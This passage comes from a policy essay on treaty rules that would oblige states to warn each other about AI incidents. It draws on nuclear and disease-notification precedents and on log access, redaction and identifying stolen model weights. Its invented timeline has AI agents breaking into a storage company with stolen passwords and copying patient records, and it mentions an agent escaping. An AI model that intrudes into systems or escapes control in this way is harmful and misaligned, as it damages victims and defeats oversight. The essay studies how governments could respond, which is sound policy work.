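| Hour 22 | A notifies B and orders the developer to keep its logs | A tells B that it has an incident to discuss and sends its terms |
| Hour 30 | B receives the agents' server addresses and the names of the stolen accounts | B asks to test the model in return |
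| Hour 36 | The storage company resets the passwords | The developer's lawyers object to the tests |
| Hour 50 | The agents try the passwords and fail | The agents get in and copy patient records |
| Hour 58 | B asks for the logs | The storage company notices the intrusion |
| Hour 96 | The two governments discuss redactions | A and B sign, and B receives the indicators |
| Hour 102 | The discussion continues | The storage company resets the passwords |
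| Day 10 | B's investigators read logs at the developer's office | B's investigators read logs and start testing the model |
| Day 30 | Model tests begin | Model tests are finished |

The indicators arrive 66 hours later under the tied rule, after the patient records are gone. B knows from A's message at hour 22 that something is wrong, but it cannot realistically ask every company in the country to change every password.

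The comparison depends on these invented times. If the agents had used the passwords at hour 10, both rules would have failed. If A and B had signed their terms years earlier, the tied rule could also have produced a full warning by hour 30. The rules would then differ only when one side believed that the other had broken its promises. If B had leaked A's last report to a newspaper, for example, A could lawfully say nothing this time under the tied rule, but under the separated rule it would still have to warn B and could complain about the leak afterwards.

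The tied rule also gives B access to the model twenty days sooner. This is the best argument for linkage in AI, because a country with no leverage may wait a long time for access that depends on goodwill. A separated rule can solve this problem only by making access to logs and models a firm duty with its own deadline. If the drafters require only the notice and leave everything else to later talks, countries like B will have good reason to prefer the tied rule.

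### Where AI differs from an outbreak

Governments run public health systems, but private companies have nearly all the evidence about AI. A treaty binds A's government, which may know nothing about an incident until the developer tells it. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that governments can't coordinate a response to threats they don't know about.

The nuclear treaty already covers accidents involving "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction or control, which includes private companies such as the owner of the Fukushima plant. A state that accepts a duty to notify has to make sure that its companies tell it in time. California's 15-day limit shows how far national law would have to change. Unless people are in imminent danger, a developer there could legally report on day 15, when the American government would have missed a 24-hour treaty deadline by two weeks.

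It may also be unclear which government has to send the warning, because the developer, its rented servers and the victim can be in three different countries. The simplest solution is to require a warning from the developer's home country and from any other country that finds out first. The health rules place a similar duty on a state that learns of a disease risk beyond its borders.

Another objection is that a bare notice may be useless. A country that hears of a reactor accident can close its schools and measure the air, but it can do little if it hears only that "an AI agent escaped". This is a good reason to set minimum contents for a notice, as the nuclear list does, and to put the indicators under the same rules as the notice. Even a bare notice has some use, because companies that hear it can stop deleting their own logs and look for strange traffic. The notifying state should also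 have to answer questions. Article 6 of the nuclear notification convention requires a notifying state to respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, to an affected state's requests for more information.

Logs can reveal sensitive information that virus samples mostly don't. A single transcript may contain a customer's medical history, the developer's training methods and a working method for breaking into a bank. Anonymous or combined reports, which Wilkinson and colleagues suggest as a stopgap, protect all three. They would help regulators see trends, but they wouldn't help B find out what happened to its hospital records.

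METR's terms with OpenAI, which combined on-site reading with redaction of the published report, are a better starting point. In an international version, an independent expert should settle disputes over redaction, because a developer facing a lawsuit will be tempted to call embarrassing passages trade secrets. The assistance convention's rule that each side uses confidential information only for the agreed purpose would also help. But that rule might not keep the logs out of court, and a developer that expects B to sue will resist opening them.

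A laboratory that receives a dangerous virus needs trained staff and secure rooms to work with it, but someone who receives model weights needs only enough computers and may be able to copy them within minutes. Legally separating reports from weights suits AI incidents well, because a state can give a complete warning and still refuse to hand over the model.

Theft is an exception because other countries may need to recognise a stolen model when it turns up on a server. The developer can send them a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that identifies exact copies but can't be used to rebuild the model. A thief could change the hash by altering a few numbers in the weights, so the developer should also send examples of how the model typically answers certain questions.

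The most serious difference is that with AI, outsiders usually can't get their own sample. Fourteen countries could detect the ruthenium on air filters in 2017 without Russia's help. American researchers got Zika from Puerto Rico, and a laboratory in Hong Kong found Omicron in a traveller. But a model that a company uses only internally exists nowhere else. If the developer and its government don't report an incident, outsiders may have no way to detect it.

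Victims' own records, such as Hugging Face's, are a partial substitute. Outsiders can also watch publicly available models for unusual behaviour, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend while stricter monitoring is politically impossible. But if an incident stayed inside a company, neither would reveal it until a later incident spread beyond the company. Victims' records also show what the agents did but not why.

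Indonesia's boycott had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because foreign laboratories could no longer check its reports once it stopped sending samples. AI incident reports lack that check from the start, so the duty to open logs has to be as firm as the duty to warn, even though developers must warn without waiting for the logs to be opened. Each year, inspectors could also check a random sample of a developer's internal alerts for incidents it should have reported.
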